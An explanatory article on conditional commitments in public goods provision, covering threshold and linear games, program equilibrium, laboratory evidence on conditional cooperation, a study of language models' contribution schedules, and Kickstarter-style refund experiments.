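# Assurance contracts, matching pledges and smart contracts as conditional commitments among many parties

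## Public goods, conditional promises and program equilibrium

A conditional commitment is a promise to do something if other people do something too. Households agree to pay for a well if enough of their neighbours join in. A donor offers to match whatever the public gives, and the backers of a crowdfunded album pay only if the appeal reaches its target. Such arrangements exist because many people would pay a share of a common cost but will not risk paying it alone. Game theorists, and more recently researchers who work on AI agents, also study a related, idealised arrangement called program equilibrium, in which each party delegates its decision to a computer program that can read the other parties' programs before it acts.

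Most of these arrangements pay for a public good, which benefits everyone in a group whether or not they helped to pay for it. A streetlight is the usual example. A household that paid nothing still gets the light, so every household has a reason to free-ride, or enjoy the good while others pay for it. Two small games with numbers show how much the strength of that reason depends on the details.

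### A game in which keeping always pays

Four players, Ann, Ben, Carla and Dev, hold 20 tokens each. Each decides, without knowing what the others will do, how many tokens to put into a common project and how many to keep. Every token in the project returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four, contributor or not. A player who contributes g tokens, in a group that contributes G tokens altogether, ends with

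20 − g + 0.4 × G.

Economists call this a linear public goods game. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr ran exactly this game in a Zurich laboratory for *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (2001).

If all four contribute everything, G is 80 and each ends with 0.4 × 80 = 32. If all four keep everything, each ends with 20. A contributed token costs its owner 1 and produces 1.6 for the group, so the group gains from every one. But only 0.4 of that 1.6 comes back to the owner, who is 0.6 worse off for having given it. The loss is the same whatever the others do, as Ann's payoffs show:

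| | The other three keep everything | The other three contribute everything |
|---|---|---|
| Ann keeps everything | 20 | 44 |
| Ann contributes everything | 8 | 32 |

In either column Ann does 12 tokens better by keeping. Keeping is therefore a dominant strategy, which means it is a player's best choice whatever the others choose. When all four keep, the result is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. It is the only Nash equilibrium in this game, and it leaves everybody 12 tokens short of what they could have had. The two-player game of this kind, in which each player either cooperates or defects, is the prisoner's dilemma. Standard theory predicts complete free-riding in both games, although half of the people Fischbacher and colleagues tested were willing to give more when others gave more.

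### A game with a threshold

Some projects are useless until they are complete. Suppose a footbridge costs 300 and ten residents each value it at 60. Each resident offers a contribution. If the offers total at least 300, a collector takes the money and builds the bridge; otherwise, everyone gets their money back. The 300 is called the threshold, or provision point. Bagnoli and Lipman's *Provision of Public Goods* (1989) analysed this game with a streetlight instead of a bridge.

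Everyone offering 30 is a Nash equilibrium. The offers total exactly 300, and each resident gains 60 − 30 = 30. A resident who offers 29 instead brings the total down to 299, so the 29 is refunded, the bridge isn't built and the resident gains nothing. A resident who offers 31 overpays. Nobody offering anything is also a Nash equilibrium. A resident acting alone could get the bridge only by paying the full 300 for something worth 60, a loss of 240, and any smaller offer would be refunded. Keeping the money is a dominant strategy for Ann, but not for a resident here, whose best reply is to offer 30 when the other nine offer 270 between them and nothing when they already cover the cost.

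There are many more equilibria. Bagnoli and Lipman show that any offers that add up to exactly the cost will do, so long as no one offers more than the project is worth to them. Five residents could pay 60 each while the other five pay nothing. Failure can also happen among people who are fairly generous. If everyone offers 26, the total is 260, and any one resident would have to go up to 66 to close the gap, which is more than the bridge is worth. The group is stuck 40 short of a bridge that it values at twice its cost. (At 27 each it would not be stuck, since one resident could go up to 57 and still gain 3.)

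Economists disagree about whether to expect the good outcome or a bad one. Bagnoli and Lipman prove that the bad equilibria disappear under a stricter test, which rules out offers above a person's own valuation, even as mistakes, and then requires each offer to remain a best reply when others occasionally make mistakes. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, thinks the good equilibrium is the fragile one. If the plan needs everyone, a single refusal is enough to stop it, so a resident who expects the others to stay away has no reason to turn up, and the others can reason the same way. Bagnoli and Lipman's proof also assumes that everyone knows what everyone else would pay, which might be true of ten neighbours but not of strangers on a website.

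Tabarrok also separates two motives for not contributing that the linear game combines. In his example, a town must build a dike before a flood. One townsman stays at home because he expects the others to finish the dike without him, which is free-riding. Another stays at home because he expects them to stop halfway and does not want to waste his effort. The second motive can deter even people who would never knowingly free-ride, if they are unsure of the others. A refund removes it, since an offer that fails costs nothing. When the plan needs every offer, as it does with ten offers of 30, no one can free-ride either, but each resident's decision still depends on what he expects the others to do.

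### Promises and commitment devices

Suppose the four players in the linear game talk first, and each promises to contribute their 20 tokens. The promises don't change Ann's payoffs. She still earns 12 more by keeping her tokens, whether or not the others honor their promises. The others learn little from Ann's promise, because a player who планned to keep her tokens would have made the same one. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses its title phrase for talk that does not directly affect anyone's payoff.

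They also warn against concluding that cheap talk never matters, because people respond to it and their responses affect payoffs. In the footbridge example, a round of promises to pay 30 leaves both the good and the bad equilibrium in place, but a resident who believes the promises now wants to pay, so talk may determine which equilibrium the group reaches. It may also fail to do so, since ignoring talk is always consistent with rationality. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* reports an experiment that fits this picture. It compared the effect of messages with that of seeing the other player's action in the previous round, across several games including the prisoner's dilemma. Messages worked better where the structure of the game made them believable, and past actions worked better where it did not.

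A bare promise can shift expectations but doesn't change the incentives in either game. A commitment device does. It is anything that binds a party to a future action so that others can rely on it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes devices that alter the rewards, such as a penalty, from devices that remove an option, as when an invading army burns its boats. Either kind would work on Ann. If she owed a fine of 13 tokens for breaking her promise, keeping her tokens would bring her 31 or 7 instead of 44 or 20, one token less than contributing in both columns.

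But an unconditional commitment protects only the others, so Ann has no reason to agree to it. If she binds herself to contribute and the others do not, she ends with 8 and they end with 28. She would want to bind herself to contribute if and only if they do. Dafoe and colleagues point out that one such commitment is enough in the prisoner's dilemma, because once one player is bound to cooperate exactly when the other does, the other prefers to cooperate.

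With four players, one such commitment is not enough. If only Ann is bound in this way, and Ben keeps his tokens while Carla and Dev contribute, Ann withholds her 20 tokens but Carla's and Dev's 40 remain. Ben ends with 20 + 0.4 × 40 = 36, which is better than the 32 he would get by contributing. His refusal leaves him worse off only if at least two of the other three withdraw; if only one still contributes, he ends with 28. A conditional commitment that is enough to sustain cooperation between two parties can be too weak in a larger group, unless most of the group makes it.

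Such commitments also raise a logical problem when several people make them at once. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) illustrates this with shop advertisements. A promise to match any competitor's price is an ordinary conditional commitment. But if two shops each promise to undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. If two players in a prisoner's dilemma each commit to copy the other, their commitments don't determine a single outcome, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy them. The paper avoids both problems by making each party's commitment device respond to the device the other party has chosen, rather than to the action that device produces. Each shop's advertisement must then name a definite price for every advertisement the other shop might print.

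### Programs that read one another

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gave this idea a concrete form. Each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action directly, and the program's output becomes the player's action. Tennenholtz started from the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs, meaning that no player gains by submitting a different program.

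One possible program for the four-player game contributes 20 tokens if every other program is identical to it and otherwise keeps everything. To make that comparison, the program needs access to its own text. The rules can supply a copy, or, as *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) explains, the programmer can write a quine, a program that reproduces its own text. Checking whether anyone gains by deviating takes four steps.

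1. All four players submit the program. Each copy compares itself with the other three, finds no difference and contributes 20. Everyone ends with 32.
2. Dev considers submitting something else. Whatever he writes, its text differs from the original, so the programs of Ann, Ben and Carla each find a mismatch and keep everything.
3. Dev's new program contributes some amount g, from 0 to 20. As nobody else contributes, he ends with 20 − g + 0.4 × g, or 20 − 0.6 × g. The most that can be is 20, when g is 0.
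4. Twenty is less than 32, so Dev does not gain. The other players are in the same position as he is, so neither do they.

Everyone contributing is therefore a program equilibrium, although in the game's only ordinary equilibrium nobody contributes. The program is also safe to submit, because it contributes only when the other three are certain to contribute too, so its owner never ends with less than 20. The idea predates the term "program equilibrium". *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) cites work by McAfee (1984), Howard (1988) and Rubinstein (1998) that contains the same program for the prisoner's dilemma.

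The bad outcome remains an equilibrium, however. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that every equilibrium in which players choose definite actions in the original game is also an equilibrium in the game of programs. If the other three players submit "always keep", no program can earn Dev more than 20, so he may as well submit "always keep" too. Letting programs read each other makes the linear game much more like the footbridge, with a good equilibrium and a bad one, and the outcome depends on what the players expect of each other.

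It also allows unequal splits like those in the footbridge example. Tennenholtz proves that a program equilibrium can produce any outcome in which each player gets at least the minimum that the others could hold that player to. The proof uses a program that assigns each player a part and punishes anyone who submits a different program. In the four-player game that minimum is 20, because a player can always keep their own 20. Ann, Ben and Carla can therefore contribute everything in a program equilibrium and end with 24 each, while Dev contributes nothing and ends with 44. No program equilibrium has only two players paying the full 20 and the others paying nothing, since those two would end with 16 each.

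The obvious weakness is that the programs must be identical. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) calls equilibria of this type extremely fragile, because two people who write the same idea in slightly different code will defect on each other. Among four players, one stray space in Dev's file takes everybody from 32 down to 20. Researchers have since designed programs that respond to how another program behaves rather than to its exact wording.

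### Four questions about a conditional commitment

Cooper and colleagues suggest that games of this kind can model some human dealings with mutually conditional commitments, and also smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold assets and move them by fixed rules. Duclaux and colleagues extend the word "program" to company bylaws and constitutions. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, more cautiously treat the cooperation possible under perfect transparency and commitment as an upper limit on what real agents could reach. How close an arrangement comes to that limit depends on the answers to four questions.

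The two kinds of commitment depend on different information. A resident's offer for the footbridge depends only on the total, not on who gave what or why. Tennenholtz's program reads the full text of every other program, so it can respond to what another player would have done in circumstances that never arise.

Under the conditional promise, the resident pays either the sum offered or nothing. The program likewise makes its owner give either 20 tokens or none, although a program could follow any rule, including one that punishes a particular person.

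Someone or something has to carry out a conditional promise. For the footbridge, the collector has to hold the money honestly and return it if the total falls short. In program equilibrium, execution is assumed. Tennenholtz notes that the computer runs the programs to determine the actions, and need not be the authority that executes them. Outside the theory, someone or something has to make sure that the 20 tokens are actually transferred.

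Neither device obliges anyone to take part. In the linear game, the experimenter automatically pays the 0.4 tokens per player. The residents have no such guarantee, because their offers bind them to pay 300 once the total is reached but do not bind the collector to build the bridge.

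## Contribution schedules in laboratory public goods games

The laboratory is a good place to find out which conditional promises people want to make, because the experimenter carries out every promise and subjects need not worry about enforcement. The usual technique is the strategy method, which the economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1967. Each subject writes down in advance a move for every situation that might arise. In a public goods game, this produces a contribution schedule, a table of what the subject will contribute for each level of the others' contributions.

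### One binding table per group

Fischbacher and colleagues applied the method to the four-player game in which every contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to each member. Each subject made two decisions without knowing the others' decisions. One was an unconditional contribution of 0 to 20 tokens. The other was a contribution table with 21 rows, in which the subject entered a contribution for each possible average contribution of the other three members, rounded to a whole token. When everyone had finished, a participant threw a four-sided die to select one member of each group. The other three members made their unconditional contributions, and the selected member contributed the amount their table listed for the average of those three.

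Suppose Ann, Ben, Carla and Dev enter unconditional contributions of 4, 6, 8 and 10 tokens, and the die selects Dev. The other three have contributed 6 on average. If Dev wrote 5 in the row for 6, he contributes 5 instead of 10. The project then holds 23 tokens and pays each of them 9.2, so Ann ends with 25.2, Ben with 23.2, Carla with 21.2 and Dev with 24.2.

Dev cannot change his mind after learning what the others gave, because the procedure contributes the 5 tokens for him. He also filled in the table before the die was rolled, when any of its 21 rows could still have cost him money, so he had a reason to take every row seriously.

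The design avoids the circularity that arises when two shops each promise to undercut the other. Only one member's table is used in each group, and the other three contributions are already fixed. Dev's contribution depends on the others' contributions, but theirs don't depend on his, so there is always exactly one outcome. The procedure amounts to a game in which three members move first and the fourth sees their average before moving. If all four tables were used at once, each would need the results of the other three as its input, and there might be several outcomes or none. Designers of mechanisms that run many conditional offers together have to solve that problem.

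A subject who cares only about money should enter zero in every row, since nobody can respond to the table by the time it applies. Fischbacher and colleagues point out that the three first movers, however, might gain by contributing if they expect a conditional cooperator to move last. An exact matcher would not be enough to make contributing profitable. An extra token from Ann raises the average by a third of a token, so a matcher adds about a third of a token, and Ann gets back 0.4 × 1⅓, or about 0.53, for a token that cost her 1. Ann also cannot see Dev's table before she decides. The tables therefore measure how willing people are to cooperate conditionally, but put very little pressure on anyone else to cooperate.

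### What people write in their tables

The subjects were 44 University of Zurich undergraduates, none of them studying economics. All correctly answered ten questions about the rules, then played once and earned about $21 on average. Fischbacher and colleagues classified 22 (50%) as conditional cooperators, whose contributions rose with the others' average. Thirteen (30%) were free riders, who entered zero in all 21 rows. Six (14%) had "hump-shaped" schedules, in which their contributions roughly matched the others' average up to 10 tokens and then declined. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns.

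Only four subjects matched the others' average exactly. Most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less, and only 11.9% of the entries in their tables were higher than the average they responded to. The researchers call this a self-serving bias. Though it seems small, it has large consequences when such people respond to one another.

Later experiments broadly confirmed the pattern. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations. The replications had not always used the same criteria for sorting people into types, so Thöni and Volk first tightened the definitions. Conditional cooperation remained the most common pattern, free-riding was frequent, and unconditional contribution of more than the minimum was very rare.

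The labels cover widely varying tables. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, describe an earlier pool of 551 subjects who produced 397 different tables, 381 of which belonged to only one person each. Only two tables, all zeros and exact matching, appeared more than a handful of times. If the conditional cooperators in that pool had each promised to cooperate only with people whose tables were identical to their own, as in Tennenholtz's program, most would have found no partner.

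### Schedules that respond to individuals

A table based on the average leaves out who gave what, so Dev's table has the same entry for contributions of 6, 6 and 6 as for 0, 0 and 18. Cheung (2013), in *New insights into conditional cooperation and punishment from a strategy method experiment*, objects that such a table isn't a full strategy in the game theorist's sense, because it doesn't give a response to every combination of the others' actions. A full table for the four-player game would need 21 × 21 × 21 = 9,261 entries, too many for anyone to fill in.

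Cheung therefore used a smaller game. Three players had 6 points each and could contribute 0, 2, 4 or 6, and each contributed point returned 0.5 points to every player. The other two players' contributions could form ten combinations, ignoring which of them gave which amount. Of the 123 subjects, at an Australian university, 33% were conditional cooperators, 50% were free riders and 17% were neither. Cheung used a stricter definition of conditional cooperation than the Zurich study did. He also cites a comparison of sixteen subject pools in which Australian students were the least cooperative, so the difference in shares between the studies may have little to do with the new table.

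The conditional cooperators did respond to how the others' contributions were divided:

| Average contribution of the other two | Conditional cooperators' mean response when the others gave similar amounts | Their mean response when the others gave less equally |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.61 (others gave 2 and 2) | 1.02 (0 and 4) |
| 3 | 2.20 (2 and 4) | 1.42 (0 and 6) |
| 4 | 3.02 (4 and 4) | 2.49 (2 and 6) |

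Participants in Cheung's experiment responded more strongly to the lower contributor. They gave about 0.55 points more for each extra point from the player who gave less, and 0.28 more for each extra point from the player who gave more. One standard model of fairness, in which people dislike earning either less or more than others, predicts that they would match the lower contribution and ignore the higher. Cheung found a milder version of that pattern. A single free rider therefore reduces others' contributions by more than his effect on the average would suggest, at least when they can see that one person is holding back.

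### Running all the tables at once

Now suppose that all four tables in the original game operate together. A consistent outcome is a set of four contributions in which each member gives exactly what their own table prescribes in response to the other three. Mathematically it is a fixed point. To keep the arithmetic clean, let tokens be divisible and averages exact. (With rounding to whole tokens, a few extra outcomes of a token or two can survive.)

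If all four members are exact matchers, each contribution must equal the average of the other three. All four must then give the same amount, because otherwise the highest contributor would be giving more than the average of the others. Any common level is consistent, whether everyone gives 0, 7 or 20. Wolff (2017) makes the same observation about pairs of perfect conditional cooperators, who can settle on any fraction of what they have. The tables alone don't determine whether the players end with 20 tokens each (if all give 0) or 32 (if all give 20).

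Now suppose that Dev is a free rider and the other three are exact matchers. Let M be the largest contribution among Ann, Ben and Carla. Whoever gives M is matching the average of two people who give at most M and one who gives nothing, so M is at most 2M/3, which is possible only if M is 0. With Dev's table, the only possible outcome is that nobody contributes, although the other three would gladly have matched one another at 20.

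No free rider is needed for this to happen. If all four members give 80% of the others' average, the largest contribution M can be no more than 0.8M, so it too must be 0. A step-by-step version shows how quickly cooperation disappears. Let the conditional cooperators begin at 20, and in each later round let every member respond to what the others gave in the round before:

| Round of responses | Each of four exact matchers | Each of three exact matchers with one free rider | Each of four who give 80% of the average |
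|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 | 13.3 | 16 |
| 2 | 20 | 8.9 | 12.8 |
| 3 | 20 | 5.9 | 10.2 |
| 5 | 20 | 2.6 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.3 | 2.1 |

Four exact matchers keep their average contribution where it started. If three of them start at 20 and one at 0, they all converge on 15, and the group's contributions stay a quarter lower than if all four had started at 20.

The same algebra works in the other direction. If Dev always gives 20 and the other three match exactly, the only consistent outcome is 20 from everyone. One stubborn person sets the level for all the matchers, high or low. Unfortunately, Thöni and Volk found frequent free-riding in these experiments and hardly any unconditional generosity. If three people in ten are free riders, as in Zurich, a randomly formed group of four has only about a 24% chance of containing none.

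Fischbacher and colleagues used this reasoning to explain why contributions usually begin well above zero and then fall when groups play the linear game repeatedly. Free riders pull the average down, conditional cooperators respond with slightly less than the new average, and contributions "spiral downwards". The explanation assumes that people's tables stay stable as they gain experience. When the subjects filled in a hypothetical table after the experiment, it was almost identical to the first one, although they had played only once in between. Cheung adds that Fischbacher and Gächter later found that the self-serving bias is enough to produce the decline without any free riders, as in the 80% column.

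Contribution tables can still sustain cooperation. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla each write "20 if the others average at least 13, otherwise 0", and Dev writes zeros. Ann sees an average of 13.3, so she gives 20, and Ben and Carla do the same. The three end with 24 each and Dev with 44. If Carla also refused, Ann and Ben would each see an average of 6.7 and withdraw, leaving her with 20, so she does better to stay in. (Everyone giving nothing is also consistent with these tables, so something would still have to select the better outcome.) Cooperation holds because the jump from 0 to 20 makes each of the three indispensable, much as the threshold does for the footbridge. But seven of the 21 entries in such a table are higher than the others' average, and the conditional cooperators in Zurich rarely went above it. Their promised contributions rose only gradually with the others' average, and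 cooperation unravels under such schedules.

*Strategically Planned Behavior in Public Good Experiments* describes an experiment that did run people's strategies against one another. Subjects submitted complete plans for a repeated public goods game, a computer simulated the game, and the subjects could revise their plans for two more simulations. Circularity doesn't arise because each plan responds to the previous period. In most of the final plans, subjects contributed everything at first, then reciprocated the others' average contribution from the previous period, and stopped cooperating at the end whatever had happened. Average contributions rose from one simulation to the next. Contributing everything at first gives exact matchers a place to start, and people planning for many periods have a reason to do it that the Zurich subjects, who played once, did not have.

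### Whether the tables express preferences or confusion

A rising table can come from a wish to be fair or from a misunderstanding of the game. Someone who thinks the linear game works like the footbridge, where a contribution pays off only if others also contribute, will write a rising table just to make money.

To separate conditional cooperation from confusion, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, had people fill in contribution tables while playing with computers. The subjects knew that the other three group members were programs contributing at random and that no other person would benefit from what they gave. A fair-minded person who understands the game should give nothing. Yet according to figures from the paper quoted by ZME Science, 36 of the 72 subjects (50%) were conditional cooperators, 15 (21%) were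 free riders and 21 (29%) showed some other pattern. That is close to the distribution in Zurich, where everyone was playing with people. The researchers also found that subjects who misunderstood the game tended to contribute more, and that the usual control questions did not guarantee understanding.

*The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) reports a much larger test in Lausanne, in which 845 people filled in one table for human groupmates and another for computers. 76% were conditional cooperators with humans, and 69% were with computers. The average contribution to computers was 89% of the average contribution to people. Only 7% of the subjects behaved as the fairness explanation predicts, cooperating conditionally with people and giving nothing to computers.

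| Study | Groupmates | Subjects | Conditional cooperators | Free riders | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fischbacher and colleagues | people | 44 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Cheung | people | 123 | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West | computers | 72 | 50% | 21% | 29% |
| *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* | people | 845 | 76% | 10% | 15% |
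| The same 845 subjects | computers | 845 | 69% | 17% | 15% |

People may bring habits of cooperation into the laboratory and apply them to computers without thinking. The Lausanne paper allows for this but argues that it would not make the tables a better measure of what people want, since a one-off game with strangers is also an unnatural setting in which a habit could misfire.

In *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games*, Katuščák and Miklánek (2022) used only human groupmates, rather than computer partners, and removed possible motives one at a time. In the last treatment, subjects responded to the average of three random numbers unrelated to anyone's contribution, and their contributions still rose with that average. In the main experiment, about two thirds of the slope of subjects' contribution schedules came from what the researchers call residual factors, such as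 confusion or being swayed by the number on the screen. About a quarter came from dislike of unequal payoffs, a tenth from conformity and almost nothing from reciprocity. In a second version, which assigned different people to each treatment, the residual share was 59%, or 45% among subjects who showed a strong understanding of the instructions.

Others think confusion explains much less. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told subjects which strategies would maximise income, and their schedules did not change. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, required subjects to pass a quiz about the incentives before playing. They found that only 2.5% to 4% misunderstood the game, and suggested that people might contribute when playing with computers because of social norms.

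That result drew two published objections. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that Wang and colleagues also asked whether a player's most profitable contribution depends on what the others contribute. It does not, but 74% of the subjects in one of the two studies got this wrong after passing the quiz. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with the older, shorter instructions, so they could not show that better instruction had removed the confusion.

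Fallucchi and colleagues offer a more convincing defence, though of a smaller group. They asked the same people to fill in contribution tables for four games. One was the usual linear game. In the other three, contributing a moderate amount was in a player's own interest, so a player who gave less hurt everybody, including themselves. In one of these, the most profitable contribution was 7 tokens whatever the others did. If the others average 3, the payoff formula gives a player £16.67 for contributing 7 but only £16.19 for matching the 3, which also costs each of the others £1.60. Someone who matched out of confusion would still write 3. Most of the people who matched one for one in the linear game avoided this error. They gave the self-interested amount where matching would have harmed the group, and matched where it helped.

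Blind imitation can't easily explain that behaviour. But these strong conditional cooperators were only about a quarter of the subjects, and Fallucchi and colleagues did not test whether they would also have matched a computer. The evidence as a whole suggests that a minority of people understand the game and match on purpose, while a good part of the average upward slope comes from something other than concern for the group. The experimenter collects a contribution whether it comes from confusion or principle, but the reason behind it affects how long the offers would last. People who have made a mistake may correct it once they see what it costs them. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) argue in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation* that such learning explains the fall in contributions over repeated rounds better than disappointment with free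 riders does.

### Schedules from language models

Researchers have begun to put the same questions to AI systems. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested Qwen 2.5, a family of openly downloadable language models. Teo described the four-player game to the model, stated the other agents' average contribution and recorded how much the model contributed. He did this twenty times for each even-numbered average from 0 to 20 and fitted a line through the answers. The slope is the number of tokens a model adds when the others' average rises by one, so an exact matcher has a slope of 1 and a free rider has a slope of 0.

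Larger models had steeper slopes. The slope ranged from 0.12 to 0.23 for the model with 1.5 billion parameters (numbers set during training), from 0.25 to 0.34 for the 7-billion-parameter model, and from 0.47 to 0.70 for the 32-billion-parameter model, depending on how much randomness Teo allowed in the output. The largest model's range is roughly that of human conditional cooperators, whose slopes Teo puts between 0.5 and 0.7.

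The resemblance did not extend to repeated play. Over ten rounds, contributions in the human data that Teo used for comparison fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' contributions, averaged over the various settings, rose slightly at every size. A contribution schedule with a slope below 1 doesn't by itself imply a collapse to zero, because the outcome also depends on how much an agent gives when the others give nothing. An agent that gave 4 tokens in that case, and 0.6 more for each token of the others' average, would settle at 10 in a group of its own copies. But Teo also found that the 32-billion-parameter model almost always kept contributing its usual amount in a round it had been told was the last, when people typically cut back.

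These figures come from a single family of fairly small models, and Teo says that other families would have to be tested before the pattern could be attributed to size. Other models may behave quite differently. He cites a benchmark of 25 models in which rates of cooperation varied 48-fold, and studies in which models trained to reason at length free-rode more. Teo also asked for one response at a time, so no model was bound by a complete schedule, as subjects were by the Zurich tables, let alone by a strategy written as code.

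## Kickstarter and the all-or-nothing funding threshold

Kickstarter is an American crowdfunding website that opened in 2009. A creator, such as a musician or a game designer, describes a project and sets a funding goal and a deadline. Backers each choose an amount to pledge, usually in return for a reward such as a copy of the album, and authorise a card payment. If the pledges reach the goal by the deadline, the site charges the cards and the creator gets the money, less fees. Otherwise, backers pay nothing.

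A Kickstarter campaign is an assurance contract, in which pledges take effect only if their total reaches a goal. Each pledge is also a contribution schedule with a single step, since the backer pays nothing if the total is below the goal and a fixed sum if it reaches or exceeds the goal.

If each backer promised to pay only if the others paid, everyone paying and no one paying could both be consistent with the promises, as with exact matchers. Kickstarter avoids this problem by counting pledges instead of payments. The pledges are recorded before any money moves, so their total determines whether the backers pay, and only one outcome is possible.

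Kickstarter also totals the pledges and charges the backers, so backers don't need to trust one another. They still have to trust the creator, because the all-or-nothing rule determines only whether the creator receives the money, not how the creator uses it.

### What a refund changes

Kickstarter has nothing to refund when a campaign fails, since it never took the money, but the effect on a backer is the same as that of a refund. To see what this does and doesn't achieve, let twenty residents want the footbridge instead of ten. It still costs 300 and is worth 60 to each of them, and each can pledge 30 or nothing, so ten pledges are enough. One resident compares pledging with not pledging:

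| How many of the other nineteen pledge | Her gain from pledging, with a refund | Her gain from pledging, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Eight or fewer (the bridge fails either way) | 0 | −30 |
| Exactly nine (her pledge completes it) | +30 | +30 |
| Ten or more (the others build it anyway) | −30 | −30 |

The three rows have probabilities f, q and s. Without a refund, she should pledge only if q is greater than s + f, which means she must think it more likely than not that her pledge will be decisive. With a refund, q only has to be greater than s, because she no longer risks paying for a bridge that never gets built (f). She still has a reason to free-ride, because the bridge may get built without her pledge (s).

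The refund's effect depends on how likely she thinks the others are to pledge. If she thinks each of them has a 30% chance of pledging, she gains about 0.6 on average by pledging with a refund and loses about 27 without one. If she thinks the chance is 50%, she loses nearly 10 on average by pledging even with a refund, because half the time the others will reach the threshold without her. So a refund does most to encourage pessimists and little to encourage people who are confident that the bridge will go ahead.

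It also doesn't get rid of the equilibrium in which nobody pledges. Cadsby and Maynes (1999), in *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*, point out that this equilibrium is no longer strict, meaning a player loses nothing by departing from it. That makes it less likely in practice.

When people can pledge any amount, a refund creates new ways to fail. Without one, the ten residents stuck at 26 each would withdraw their pledges, because each would rather keep the 26 than lose it. Bagnoli and Lipman can rule out such outcomes only by using a stricter test of equilibrium, and experiments are needed to show whether real people behave as that test requires.

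### Thresholds and refunds in the laboratory

Cadsby and Maynes ran the closest comparison. They put Canadian students in groups of ten and gave each student 10 tokens per round, any part of which the student could contribute. If the group reached the threshold, every member received the same reward, contributor or not. In some sessions a group that fell short got its tokens back, and in others it lost them. These are the results of the 25-round sessions with a threshold of 50 tokens, for the rewards that the researchers tried both ways (figures separated by commas or "and" come from different groups):

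| Reward to each player | Rounds funded, no refund | Rounds funded, refund | Average total in the last five rounds, no refund | Average total in the last five rounds, refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 0 and 0 | 7 | 0.3 and 0.0 | 49.2 |
| 11 | 2, 1 and 6 | 5 | 33.0, 10.4 and 31.9 | 48.2 |
| 20 | 9 and 1 | 11 | 48.0 and 7.0 | 53.4 |
| 30 | 1 and 11 | 15 | 5.7 and 50.9 | 50.3 |

Each row has only one refund group, so the individual numbers don't mean much, but the difference in how groups failed is clearer. Several groups without a refund started near the threshold, missed it repeatedly and gave up, while no group with a refund collapsed like that. One of the no-refund groups with a reward of 30 averaged 47.5 tokens in rounds 6 to 10 and 5.7 in the last five.

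Contributions in refund groups stayed just below the threshold. One group of ten, with a threshold of 75 tokens and a reward of 10 for each member, averaged 73.8 tokens over its last five rounds and missed every time. Each miss left every member 2.5 tokens worse off than if the group had met the threshold with equal contributions. Experimenters call shaving one's contribution in this way "cheap riding".

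Other experiments, described in *The Private Provision of Public Goods* (Rose, Clark and colleagues, 1999), mostly agree. Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker (1989) found that a money-back guarantee significantly increased contributions when people could give any amount. When people could give only all or nothing, Dawes and colleagues (1986) found no significant effect, but Rapoport and Eshed-Levy (1989) did.

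Raising the threshold can increase contributions but make success less likely. Suleiman and Rapoport (1992) had groups of five, with 5 tokens each, play for a fixed reward without a refund. When the threshold rose from 10 tokens to 20, average contributions rose from 53% to 73% of people's tokens, but the share of successful attempts fell from 85% to 39%. Cadsby and Maynes found that a high threshold discouraged provision only in groups without a refund. This makes sense if people are deterred by how much they could lose.

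Contributions also depend on how much the good is worth relative to the threshold. Croson and Marks (1999), in *Step Returns in Threshold Public Goods*, measured this by the "step return", the good's total value to the group divided by the threshold. The footbridge for ten has a step return of 600/300, or 2, and the rows of the table above range from 1.5 to 6. Croson and Marks analysed earlier experiments and ran their own with low, medium and high step returns, and people contributed more when the return was higher. Equilibrium theory doesn't predict this, since it gives no reason why a larger surplus should favour the funded equilibrium over the unfunded one.

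Most of these groups were too small to model a funding website well, so Rose and colleagues ran a test with 100 students in a single class. Each had $5 and could pay $3 to join a group investment. If at least 40 joined, every student received a personal return of between $0.50 and $5.50, whether or not they had joined, plus 3 cents for each person beyond the fortieth. If fewer joined, the experimenters refunded the fees. The students played once, and each knew only their own return.

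Forty-seven students joined, so the investment went ahead. One would expect about 50 to join if the group included everyone who stood to get back more than $3 and half of those who stood to get back exactly $3. Some students with low returns paid more than the investment was worth to them, but the total stayed close to 50 because some with high returns free-rode. Students who said they cared more about the group's earnings were more likely to join.

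Afterwards the students guessed how many others had joined. None guessed 39, the only number at which their own $3 would have been decisive. A strictly selfish student who was sure of any other number had nothing to gain by joining, but nearly half the students joined. In the terms of the footbridge table, the students acted as if q hardly mattered. The success of thresholds in large groups doesn't depend mainly on each person seeing their own contribution as indispensable.

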